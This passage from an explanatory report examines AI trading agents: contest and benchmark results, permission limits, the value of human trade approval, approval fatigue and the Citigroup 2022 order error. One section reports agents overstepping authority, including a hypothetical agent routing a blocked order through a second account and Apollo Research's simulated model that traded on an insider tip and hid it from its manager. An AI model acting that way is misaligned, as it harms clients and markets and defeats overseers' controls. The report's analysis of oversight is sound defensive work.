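| Alpha Arena, later season (ThinkAdvisor) | 8 models, $10,000 each in four contests | Two weeks | The models together lost about a third; 6 of 32 results were profitable |
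| Agentic Trader (HKU Business School) | 10 models, $100,000 each | Six weeks from April 2026 | From a gain of 9.9% (Qwen) to a loss of 15.1% (DeepSeek) |
| DX Terminal Pro (Barton and colleagues) | 3,505 customer accounts | 21 days from 26 February 2026 | The median account lost 51%; 16% were profitable |
| DXAP (Barton and colleagues) | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000 | 69 days from 8 June 2026 | In the last week, 15% of active accounts gained, against 53% of human retail accounts |

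Holding cash would have beaten four of the six models in Alpha Arena's first season and 26 of the 32 results in the later one. Trading costs were only part of the problem. Qwen won the first season, but its fees of $1,654 came to almost three quarters of its final profit of $2,232. Gemini's fees of $1,331, however, made up less than a quarter of its loss, and Claude lost 31% on only 38 trades.

The agents on DXAP also managed risk badly. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by market volatility at the time. Median leverage was five times in every group, although the market was almost six times as volatile in the highest group as in the lowest. The agents were bad at selling too. About 43% of positions moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day, and almost half of these still closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues estimate that a mechanical exit rule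 would have added 0.39% per position.

The comparison with human traders covers only a short period, and the humans came from a leaderboard, so they may not represent ordinary customers. The simulated accounts also overstated the agents' performance, since the agents paid no funding charges and their orders didn't move the price.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) reports on one simulated account run by several cooperating agents over a single period. The account earned more than SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but had deeper losses along the way. An investor with no skill at choosing shares would get the same pattern in a rising market by borrowing to hold one and a half times as much SPY.

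Academic researchers have built more orderly tests. *StockBench* (2025) gives agents daily prices, company fundamentals and headlines, and Wang explains that it uses only data from the months after the models' training text ends. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), agents traded American shares and bet on Polymarket, a prediction market, over 50 days of live data. *AI-Trader* (2025) covers American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and requires agents to find their own information. It concludes that agents beat the market more readily in highly liquid markets than in those driven by government policy, and that risk control determines how well their results carry over between markets. *When Agents Trade* (2025) covered two months of trading when it was published. *LiveMACE* (2026) runs its agents every four hours and records both their earnings and what tools and memory contribute.

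### Skill, luck and the rising market

Alpha Arena could hardly have shown whether a model had skill, because it lasted 17 days, and the standard-error formula for Sharpe ratios gives a margin of about plus or minus nine on an annual ratio measured over that period. A contest's end date also matters a great deal. On 27 October 2025, Qwen and DeepSeek had both roughly doubled their money, but a week later most of the gains were gone.

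Nearly every contest also produces a profitable model to write about. If each of six models has a 30% chance of making money by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. ThinkAdvisor cites a count by the blog Flat Circle, which followed 11 contests. Every contest had at least one model that made money, but the median model made money in only two. A good result in one contest is also a poor guide to the next. DeepSeek came second of six in Alpha Arena's first season and last of ten at HKU, though the HKU contest used a later version and a different market.

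Wang's study separates skill from luck better because it repeats the test. Six models, none among the largest, traded shares in 56 big American companies in 91 runs, starting each run with $100,000. The agents made decisions every five trading days and could hold up to ten shares. Wang simulated a rising market in 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. SPY returned 12.1% in the 2026 period, which ran from 2 January to 11 November.

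For each run, Wang estimated alpha, the return left after subtracting gains from the general market and from styles such as favouring growth companies or recent winners. No run had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return. A simple trend-following rule made more money than any of the agents.

A lack of alpha over one year is weak evidence that an agent has no skill, since even a skilled agent would usually fail that test. The individual decisions give more information. Wang compared each one with the same decision applied to a random share from the same sector on the same day. The agents' average percentile rank was 54, compared with an expected 50 for an agent without skill. They consistently bought the companies with the most positive news, but two models did equally well when Wang removed the headlines.

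Many of the test dates fell before the models' training text ended, so memory should have helped the agents on those dates. This makes their poor results more convincing. The study is weaker evidence about agents with the largest models, web search or a hedge fund's own data, because Wang's agents received a fixed set of indicators and at most three headlines per share.

Two runs of the same model, with identical instructions and data, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If the results follow a normal distribution, this implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points between runs. Six single runs of one model would then typically spread over about 12 points from best to worst, more than the 8.7 points between the best and worst of Wang's six models in 2026. A contest that runs each model once can therefore produce its entire ranking by chance. A researcher would need about 37 runs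 of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points between two models, and the result would apply only to the market period tested.

Barton and colleagues found something similar when they replayed 416 real trading situations with several leading models. The models' decisions did not differ significantly in quality, but some model families were much more consistent from one replay to the next.

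More favourable results often come from backtests with timing errors. If a company publishes good news at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes, a backtest that matches news by date lets the agent buy at that day's 16:00 price. Wang tested a rule that bought after good earnings news and sold short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when they were matched by minute and trades were made at the next opening.

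*How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) points out that many studies assume every order fills completely at the closing price, which favours strategies that trade a lot. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), which examined 18 studies of trading agents, warns that profitable backtests don't establish an advantage an investor could use, and that repeated runs can't correct for a researcher choosing the prompt or period with the best results.

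Some practitioners think public tests understate what the technology can do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should do better inside a good hedge fund, which has its own research and better execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects firms to keep a successful agent secret. That is plausible, since competitors could copy a profitable strategy if it were published, but secrecy isn't evidence that such agents exist. Izydorczyk found no lasting edge in any bot he tracked.

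### What firms use agents for

Investment firms mostly use agents for work that comes before a trade. The best-known example is AlphaGPT at Man Group, a British investment manager. According to the CFA Institute, Man Group's quantitative equity unit confirmed in mid-2025 that it had deployed the system, which generates trading ideas, writes the code for them and runs backtests.

Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research* describes how AlphaGPT divides the work. One agent proposes a hypothesis, a second turns it into a program that uses the firm's databases, and a third checks the statistics, the risk and whether the idea makes economic sense. Man Group reported that the system produced dozens of viable ideas in minutes. It also reported an error it calls drift, in which the system describes one idea and programs a slightly different one. For example, AlphaGPT might propose buying companies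 whose loan terms have improved and then write code that buys companies with less debt. Even a sound backtest of that code would not test the original idea.

The firm logs every assumption and step. An investment committee reviews the economic reasoning, and technology staff review the code separately. AI-generated ideas must meet the same thresholds as human ones. These thresholds may be too lenient for a system that tests far more ideas than people do, though a mistake at this stage does not commit any money.

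Republic World also reports that Balyasny, an American hedge fund firm, used an agent to cut an economic scenario analysis from two days to about 30 minutes. The figure comes from a case study published by OpenAI, which supplies the technology. InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* reports that Goldman Sachs was working with Anthropic to automate trade accounting and client vetting. Moody's describes agents that extract financial figures and summarise earnings calls. It adds that Franklin Templeton, which manages more than $1.5 trillion, has partnered with Sentient to develop an environment for stress-testing agents.

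Some agents already choose investments, at least in simulations. InvestmentNews describes a research note of 9 July 2026 about eight agents that sort markets into four economic conditions and shift money accordingly. In backtests over about two decades, all eight beat a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds after adjusting for risk, and the best added 0.7 percentage points a year. But the agents ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models, so their results for the 2008 financial crisis may reflect memorized training data rather than prediction.

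Running an agent is cheap. STEWARD traded a simulated $100,000 account from 8 April to 10 September 2026 without human intervention in any trade, and its model calls cost $455, which is an annual rate of about 1.1% of the account. That sum would be negligible for the hypothetical fund, so the cost of the technology doesn't stop it from letting an agent trade.

### Customers who connect their own agents

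Individual investors can let AI agents trade for them without approval from a fund's risk committee. harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* reports that by June 2026 the American broker Robinhood had introduced a service that lets customers trade through AI agents. Building such a system also takes less technical skill than it used to. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes using an AI coding agent to build a system that trades on prediction markets around the clock without supervision.

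According to Republic World, retail investors' automated orders in India have had to carry an identifier from the exchange since 1 April 2026, and software providers must go through a registered broker. These rules help the authorities trace an order but don't limit what an agent can buy.

What an agent can do with a customer's money depends on the account's permissions. A customer might let an agent read prices but not trade, trade but not withdraw money, or use only a small separate account. On the platforms that Barton and colleagues studied, customers gave their agents written instructions and chose a level from one to five for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification. On DX Terminal Pro, the chosen level took precedence over the written instructions. Agents with the lowest activity setting traded somewhat more if customers insisted on it in writing, but stayed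 close to the setting. DXAP showed customers the same kind of control, but written instructions routinely overrode the setting for trading frequency, so it wasn't a reliable limit.

### Agents that exceed their authority

A rogue trader is an employee who takes positions that the firm hasn't authorised. The traders in St. Clair's November 2026 article worried about agents doing the same. An agent can do this without greed or malice, just by pursuing a goal too persistently.

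Suppose the fund tells its agent to own one million shares of the manufacturer by the close. At 900,000 shares, the gateway blocks the next order because of a daily limit. If the agent can also use a second account, it may buy the remaining 100,000 shares there. A human trader would know that the limit was there to stop her, but the agent may treat the blocked order as just another problem to solve, like a slow data feed. A more capable agent is more likely to find such a workaround.

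In a 2023 simulation by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, a language model managing a share portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations during tests. All of these agents went beyond what people had authorised, though none was in use at an investment firm. *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust* (Mannix, 2026) recommends that risk managers take a more adversarial approach to these systems.

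The obvious precaution is to give the agent very little access. The fund could put $1 million in a separate account, forbid borrowing and short selling, and give the agent no means of reaching any other account. The agent then can't lose more than $1 million (0.05% of the fund's assets) in the market, however strange its reasoning becomes, and it can't finish the million-share purchase through another account.

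Such permissions have to be in software that the agent can't change. Written rules do influence agents. When Wang added a rule asking for 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets, the share of a GPT-5.6 Luna agent's money in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. But these figures are averages over whole runs, so they don't show that the agent kept enough cash every week.

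Barton and colleagues report a more discouraging result from having agents work out how far the price could move before the exchange would forcibly close the position. The agents stated this distance in 45% of the cycles in which they opened a position, but chose the same position sizes anyway. The exchange closed 5.8% of the positions for which they stated it, compared with 1.2% of the others, probably because agents tended to state it when they were trading aggressively. Agents that chased recent price trends at the highest frequency setting accounted for 62% of all forced closures but only 11% of positions. At lower frequency settings, none of the 411 trend-chasing positions were forcibly closed. The platform could probably prevent more losses by no longer allowing agents to combine trend chasing with the highest frequency setting than by improving the prompt.

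An agent with narrow permissions can still do harm. If it sells and rebuys the whole $1 million account every trading day, at a cost of 0.1% for each sale and each purchase, the account loses about 39% in 250 trading days even if prices don't move. Every order could be within the limits, so the fund would also need a cap on total trading or total costs.

Limiting the orders an agent can place doesn't stop it from trading on inside information. An order for 5,000 shares looks the same at the gateway whether the agent based it on published accounts or on a confidential document about a takeover. The fund also has to control what the agent can read, which is hard if the agent has access to the whole firm's email and documents.

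The restrictions also remove much of the reason for using an agent. An agent that may buy only one company's shares, up to a fixed number and below a fixed price, has about as much freedom as an execution algorithm but is slower and less predictable. To benefit from an agent's ability to read documents and choose between companies, the fund has to allow it more choices, and some of these will be bad ones that no fixed limit can rule out in advance.

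## When human approval catches errors

The fund can have a person approve each trade the agent proposes, to catch bad trades that its hard limits allow. The reviewer will stop some bad trades and miss others, and will also stop some good ones. Her value to the fund depends on how often she does each.

### What a review is worth

On average, reviewing one proposal is worth

p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·G − c

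Here p is the share of proposals that are bad, h is the share of bad proposals the reviewer blocks, and L is the loss if a bad one goes through. The share of good proposals she blocks is f, the gain from a good one is G, and the cost of the review is c.

Suppose an AI agent proposes ten trades a day of about $1 million each, and 5% of them are bad. A bad trade loses $40,000 and a good one gains $5,000. A human reviewer costs the fund $3,000 a day, including her bonus and data, or $300 per proposal. She blocks 10% of the good trades, which reduces gains by an average of $475 per proposal. If she also blocks half of the bad trades, she prevents an average of $1,000 in losses per proposal, and the fund is $225 better off after her cost. If she blocks only 20% of them, she prevents $400 in losses and the fund is $375 worse off. Over 2,500 proposals a year, the fund gains about $560,000 in the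 first case and loses about $940,000 in the second. She has to block about 39% of the bad trades for the fund to break even.

The fund can't tell from her override rate which kind of reviewer she is. If she blocks half of the bad trades and 10% of the good ones, she blocks 12% of all proposals. A colleague who blocks 12% at random has the same override rate but costs the fund $630 per proposal. In this example, a reviewer's block rate has to be about 2.4 times as high for bad trades as for good ones before she recovers any of her own cost.

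As the agent makes fewer bad proposals, the same reviewer becomes less useful. If the reviewer catches 50% of bad proposals and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, review breaks even when 3.9% of proposals are bad. If only 1% are bad, review loses an average of $595 per proposal.

Rare disasters have the opposite effect. If one bad trade in a hundred loses $4 million instead of $40,000, the average loss from a bad trade almost doubles, and the reviewer who catches only 20% roughly breaks even. A fund that estimates L from a few quiet years may therefore cancel reviews worth keeping.

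### The cost of waiting

Human approval takes time, and a forecast loses value as other traders act on the same information. If the value halves every τ minutes, a delay of t minutes loses a fraction 1 − 2^(−t/τ) of it. If the value halves every ten minutes, as it might after an earnings announcement, a five-minute approval loses 29% of it. If the value halves every ten trading days, the same approval loses about 0.1%.

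The delay reduces the gain on every good trade the reviewer approves. In the example, this costs about $4 per proposal for the slow forecast and about $1,250 for the fast one. Even a reviewer who caught every bad trade would lose the fund money on the fast forecast, unless she also blocked fewer good trades. Cutting the approval time to 30 seconds would reduce the cost of delay to about $146, but she would have to be at her desk. If she is away for an hour, 98% of the fast forecast's value will be gone when she returns.

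With a slow forecast, the reviewer can question a trade instead of rejecting it. Suppose she sends doubtful proposals back for a second look the next day, and all the good ones pass. The good trades she questioned then lose about 7% of their value instead of all of it. Even if she catches only 20% of the bad trades, review gains about $37 per proposal after the cost of the second look, instead of losing $375.

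### Aversion and over-reliance

Reviewers block too many good trades when they distrust a good model and let bad trades through when they trust it too much. Researchers call the distrust "algorithm aversion", a preference for human judgment even when the algorithm performs better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in 2015 in people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes, and reported in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) considers reputation as a motive. This is easy to imagine at a fund, where a manager who always follows the model gives her employer no evidence of her own skill.

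Other experiments found the reverse. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises a series in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm when forecasting the popularity of songs or whether two people would be attracted to each other. The effect weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is closer to a portfolio manager's position. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts also responded differently from laypeople. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), aversion is often stronger among experts in the field.

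In an investment game described in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), about 56% of players initially adopted a human adviser's advice and 58% adopted an algorithm's. By the seventh day, adoption was 16 percentage points higher for the algorithm's advice. The players were online workers, who may be more comfortable with technology than most people.

A manager may also compromise between her own view and the model's proposal. This is sensible if the model's judgment is as good as hers, but it only partly corrects the model's mistakes. If she would have chosen a $17 million position in the manufacturer and moves halfway toward the optimiser's inflated $50 million, the fund holds about $33 million. The fund can reduce the model's influence on her by having her write down a position before she sees the model's.

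None of these experiments had professional investors reviewing a fund's trades. They are good evidence that both kinds of error happen, but they don't measure h and f for a trading desk.

Studies of real overrides come mostly from outside markets. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The more often managers hired against the test's recommendations, the worse their workers were on average. Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at supply-chain companies whose staff could adjust the computer's figure. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, but small ones often reduced it, and upward adjustments helped much less often than downward ones. People probably make large changes when they know something specific, such as a cancelled order, and small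 ones when they merely feel they should contribute.

If fund managers behave the same way, the fund should worry more about a manager who trims every position by 5% than about one who occasionally rejects a trade outright. It should also ask managers to explain each change or rejection. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) reports that people's acceptance of algorithmic advice depends largely on their confidence in their own decisions, and a manager's confidence may not match her skill.

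### How many errors people catch

Three experiments from 2026 measured how well people check the actions of AI agents. None involved trading, but together they give a rough idea of h and f.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny actions that an agent proposed in email, document and purchasing tasks. Some actions looked harmless on their own but broke a rule because of an earlier step, such as sending an approved auditor a file that contained forbidden data. One group saw only a short description of the action, while another saw the user's original instructions, the agent's earlier steps and a sentence explaining the combined effect.

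In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve every action. For others, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request.

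The third experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), used Claude Code, a coding agent that asks programmers to approve commands. 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through each session Anthropic replaced one approval request with one for an obviously dangerous command.

The table applies the results to the hypothetical fund's losses, gains and review costs. For Anthropic's testers, it uses an assumed f of 3%, the share of requests that ordinary Claude Code users reject.

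| Study and arrangement | Share of bad proposals | Bad ones blocked (h) | Good ones blocked (f) | Value per proposal at the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% | 8% | $204 |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect explained | 50% | 76% | 14% | $544 |
| Yan, person approves every action | 39% | 60% | 6% | $612 |
| Yan, model passes on ten of 18 actions | 39% | 54% | 3% | $631 |
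| Anthropic, coding commands | One per session | 14% | 3% (assumed) | −$171 |

The reviewers did worst where bad proposals were rarest. Rarity is a plausible explanation but may not be the whole one, because the studies also differ in their tasks and participants. Someone who has approved forty harmless commands in a row expects the next to be harmless too, and so reads it with less suspicion than someone who knows that half of the requests are bad. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At a 5% block rate, review would cost the fund about $340 per proposal. A trading desk where one proposal in twenty is bad probably resembles Anthropic's experiment more than the other two.

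This decline is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants said they had given up reviewing information because they were short of time, tired or had too much of it to read. A rising approval rate can therefore look like growing trust when people have stopped reading.

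Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. This result supported the company's decision to make the check the default in its own product. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and the article doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the check blocked in the experiment. If a similar check caught 89% of the fund's bad trades, it could block up to 37% of the good ones before it cost more than it saved, ignoring its running costs.

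The information shown to reviewers also affects how many errors they catch. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 55% of the bad actions when they saw the short description, 33% when they saw the earlier steps as a plain chronological log, and 24% when the combined effect of the steps was explained. The difference between the log and the explanation could be due to chance, so most of the measurable benefit came from having the information at all. But the log took a median of 39 seconds to review, compared with 16 for the short description, and people found it much more demanding.

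*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, people had approved a command without being able to tell what it would do. An approval screen for trades has the same weakness if it shows only "buy 50,000 shares". A manager approving the trade also needs to see the order's value, the total position afterwards and the facts behind the recommendation, with a link to the accounts so she can check them.

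### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The Citigroup error of 2 May 2022 shows how warnings can fail when a professional trader is handling real money, although it didn't involve AI. The trader typed in the order and then had to approve it. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the error and set out fines totalling £61.6 million for Citigroup's London trading company.

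On a bank holiday in Britain, a client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader planned to hedge part of the bank's exposure by selling $58 million of European shares. A tool for listing the shares was unavailable, so at 8:54 a.m. the trader entered the trade directly into the order system. The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 different shares worth $444 billion.

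The trader checked one field that normally showed the basket's value. The field relied on a price feed that wasn't working, and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

At 8:56, a window opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most of the 711 were soft warnings, which a trader could override. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, because market data was missing. The trader could cancel everything or click "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling. Hard limits still removed 58 orders worth $248 billion.

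A final confirmation then showed 291 orders worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK". The execution system rejected seven orders and began working on the other 284, worth $189 billion, with an algorithm that would spread the selling over the day.

Staff responsible for monitoring for such problems also missed it. The team that normally monitored the bank's own orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but didn't act on them. When European shares fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why. Another team's monitoring system filtered out most of the alerts. That team emailed at 9:31 and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

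The trader found the mistake by accident at 9:07. While checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly, the trader opened a risk screen that showed a large and growing short position in European shares. Cancelling the order took several attempts, and it stopped at 9:10. The bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

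The trader had three chances to catch the error before any selling began: the value field, the list of warnings and the final confirmation. If three independent reviewers each catch half of all errors, only one error in eight gets through. One person checking three times offers much less protection, because someone who is sure they typed $58 million tends to read every screen expecting that number. A second person without that expectation would have been more likely to notice $196 billion.

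Better warnings might have helped, but the final confirmation was short and contained the right number. A hard limit on the value of the whole basket was a more reliable remedy. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but London had none. The FCA concluded that this limit would have cancelled every order in the basket. Citigroup added it in London eleven days after the error.

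Slow execution also limited the loss. In 14 minutes, the algorithm sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received, and automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion.

### Testing the reviewer

A fund can measure its own reviewers instead of relying on experiments with programmers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the user catches, tracking whether the user disagrees with the agent less over time, and rotating people between tasks. At a fund, the planted error might be a proposal that cites a loan the company doesn't have or confuses shares with dollars. Software has to stop any planted proposal the reviewer approves before it reaches the broker.

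If a reviewer really catches half of the errors, the fund needs to plant about 80 to show that she does better than the break-even rate of 39%. At one a day, this takes about four months. The planted errors would also nearly triple the share of bad proposals she sees, which may make her more alert. That alertness would be useful, but her catch rate could fall again once the fund stops planting errors.

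The fund could instead use market prices to track what the blocked trades would have earned, but this takes much longer. Over ten trading days, the profit or loss on a $1 million position in a typical share has a standard deviation of about $60,000. The trades that the better reviewer blocks would have lost an average of about $4,400 each, so the fund would need about 750 blocked trades, or two and a half years of them, to see that she helps. Planted errors are therefore a better test of whether she notices factual mistakes, though they can't show whether she has good judgment about which companies will do well.

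### Which trades to send to a person

Requiring approval for every trade gives the fund the broadest coverage but takes the most attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks for approval of more actions can be less safe, because a tired reviewer approves the dangerous one too. Suppose the agent proposes 100 trades a day, five of them bad. If the reviewer has to look at all 100, she catches 20% of the bad ones, or one trade. If software shows her only the 20 most suspicious trades, including four of the bad ones, she has time to catch half of those four, or two trades. She also blocks about two good trades instead of nine or ten. On the earlier figures, the fund gains about $66,000 a day from the selective review and loses $37,500 from reviewing everything. The benefit depends on how well the software picks trades, since the fifth bad trade goes through unreviewed.

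Yan's results suggest that this division of work is practical. Participants who saw 10 of the 18 actions blocked almost as many bad ones as those who saw all 18, and they blocked fewer good ones.

A threshold based on order size is simpler. If gains and losses are proportional to order size, a bad trade always loses 4% of its value and a good one always gains 0.5%. With the reviewer who catches half of the bad trades, review pays for itself on orders above about $570,000 and is worth about $26,000 on the $50 million purchase. With the reviewer who catches 20%, it never pays for itself, because blocking a good trade also costs more on larger orders. The threshold has to apply to the total bought in one company, so that splitting the order doesn't avoid it.

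*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a more detailed version, in which software blocks dangerous actions, approves low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The fund can reverse a small purchase of a heavily traded share for a few hundred dollars, but reversing a large position in a rarely traded bond could take weeks.

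These rules help only if they settle most cases in advance. A third group in Yan's experiment set its own rules for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They blocked only 40% of the bad actions, less than either other group, and had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through. A portfolio manager who sets "ask me" for every kind of trade would get just as many requests as before. Approving whole plans probably makes more sense. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual commands. The gap suggests that people read plans more carefully, though a plan may also need more correction than a command.

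Reviewing a random sample of trades is a poor way to stop individual errors. If the fund reviews one trade in ten, nine out of ten bad trades never reach a reviewer. But sampling works well for estimating how often the agent is wrong. The reviewer can spend several hours on each trade without delaying it, because it has already happened. If she finds ten bad trades in a sample of 200, the true share is probably between 3% and 9%. This range includes the 3.9% at which reviewing every trade becomes worthwhile, so the fund would need a larger sample to decide.

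Finally, a human on the loop causes no delay, but has to notice problems quickly. In a separate Citigroup incident in May 2021, people reacted too slowly to contain a fast fault, as they had at Knight Capital. The PRA found that a faulty system was sending about 600 orders a second for one share. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff had cancelled the parent order by 14:45. By then the system had generated more than a million orders, so at that rate it had probably been running for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed. Four months earlier, a software bug had disabled the control that should have blocked the duplicate orders and alerted the monitoring staff.

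### Whether approval can last

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* that having a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic". She expects the financial system to operate more autonomously, at greater scale and speed, and pointed out that existing rules were written without autonomous agents in mind. She suggested that firms may need more sophisticated governance and accountability, and that markets may need guardrails to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a meltdown. She acknowledged that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

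Breeden's argument is convincing for small, fast decisions. Approving every order of 5,000 shares would take a busy desk more hours than there are in a day, and tired reviewers would catch very little. Her argument is weaker for the decision to buy the million shares. The fund makes few such decisions, the forecast behind each one loses almost no value in an hour, and a mistake is expensive. Her claim was about approving all agent actions, so a fund could accept it and still require approval for every new position.

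The fund also has good reason to require approval while an agent is new, because it doesn't yet know how many of the agent's proposals are bad. If the share is 20%, even the reviewer who catches only a fifth of the bad proposals is worth $900 per proposal. The reviews also produce a record of the agent's errors, which the fund can use to decide which trades no longer need approval.

A person can have information that neither the agent nor an automated check has. If the agent has the wrong date for the manufacturer's loan, a second language model reading the same notes will probably miss the error, but an analyst who phoned the company last week might catch it. Anthropic argues that its automated check outperforms ordinary users, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

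Many in the industry want to keep human approval for now. Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, describes speakers at a Bloomberg event who stressed the importance of a human in the loop, and asks how long this will last. For a fund, the answer depends partly on how it staffs the reviews. A manager who approves three purchases a week, with time to read the accounts, may catch enough errors to justify the cost. If the fund gives her 300 approvals a day on top of her other work, the reviews still cost money and delay purchases but provide little protection.

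## What an explanation of a model is worth

The manager who approves three purchases a week can check the facts behind a proposal, such as when a loan falls due, but the forecast is harder to check. If a machine-learning model turned two hundred quantities into a forecast of 10%, she can't learn from the manufacturer's accounts why it wasn't 6%.

The fund could give her an interpretable model, which is one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Such a model might add 2 points to the forecast if the share has risen over the past year, add 1 point if it is cheap relative to earnings, and do nothing else. Or the fund could keep an opaque model and give her an after-the-fact explanation, which a second method produces once the output exists. Because that explanation is separate from the model, it can describe the model incorrectly.

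*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) describes three common methods of this kind. SHAP splits a forecast into contributions from each of the model's inputs. LIME makes slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. For example, if the manufacturer's debt had been 15% higher, the model might not have favoured it.

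### Who needs to know what

A portfolio manager mainly needs to know what the model has already taken into account. Suppose an analyst learns that a manufacturer is about to lose a large customer. If the model has no information about this, the manager should lower its forecast for the manufacturer's shares. But if the share price has already fallen on the news and the model uses recent price changes, lowering the forecast may count some of the bad news twice. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a similar point about judges, who can't tell how far to adjust an opaque risk score for facts it leaves out.

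The risk officer needs to know when the model is likely to fail and which positions would lose money when it does. If most of the forecasts depend on recent price rises, one reversal could cause losses across even a portfolio of three hundred holdings in twenty industries.

A client usually asks why the fund lost money last year and whether it still follows the strategy he paid for, and rarely about a single trade. A supervisor wants evidence that the firm understands and controls the model, including records that let someone reproduce a decision. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) similarly matches risk teams with stress tests, traders and portfolio managers with quick visual attributions, retail investors with plain text, and regulators with traceable documentation.

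### A Shapley attribution

SHAP is named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the participants. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the participants and its forecast as the proceeds.

Suppose a model forecasts how far a share will beat the average share. It uses momentum (how much the share has risen lately) and valuation (how cheap it is). The model forecasts 0% with no inputs, 2% with momentum alone, 1% with valuation alone and 5% with both. The inputs' separate effects add up to 3 points. The other 2 points come from the combination, because the model raises its forecast further when a cheap share is also rising.

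The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes.

| Order | Momentum adds | Valuation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, then valuation | 2 | 3 |
| Valuation, then momentum | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

For n inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's forecast using only those inputs. With two inputs, each weight is one half, so momentum's share is ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (5 − 1) = 3. A model with 94 inputs has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible sets, so software has to estimate the answer or use a shortcut for a particular kind of model, such as one built from decision trees.

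The result shows that this forecast depends somewhat more on momentum than on valuation, but it does not show how far the forecast would fall without momentum. It would drop from 5% to 1%, a fall of 4 percentage points. The method credits momentum with only 3 of those points because it assigns half of the joint effect to valuation. A risk officer who wants to know the effect of removing momentum should use the 4-point figure.

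The attribution also doesn't show whether the forecast is any good. The contributions add up to 5 whether the share goes on to gain 20% or lose 20%. Cheap, rising shares may really do better, or the model may have fitted noise, and the method works the same way in either case. But the attribution can expose a mistake. If momentum contributes 3 points and the manager knows the share has been falling for months, the price data is probably wrong.

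### Correlated inputs

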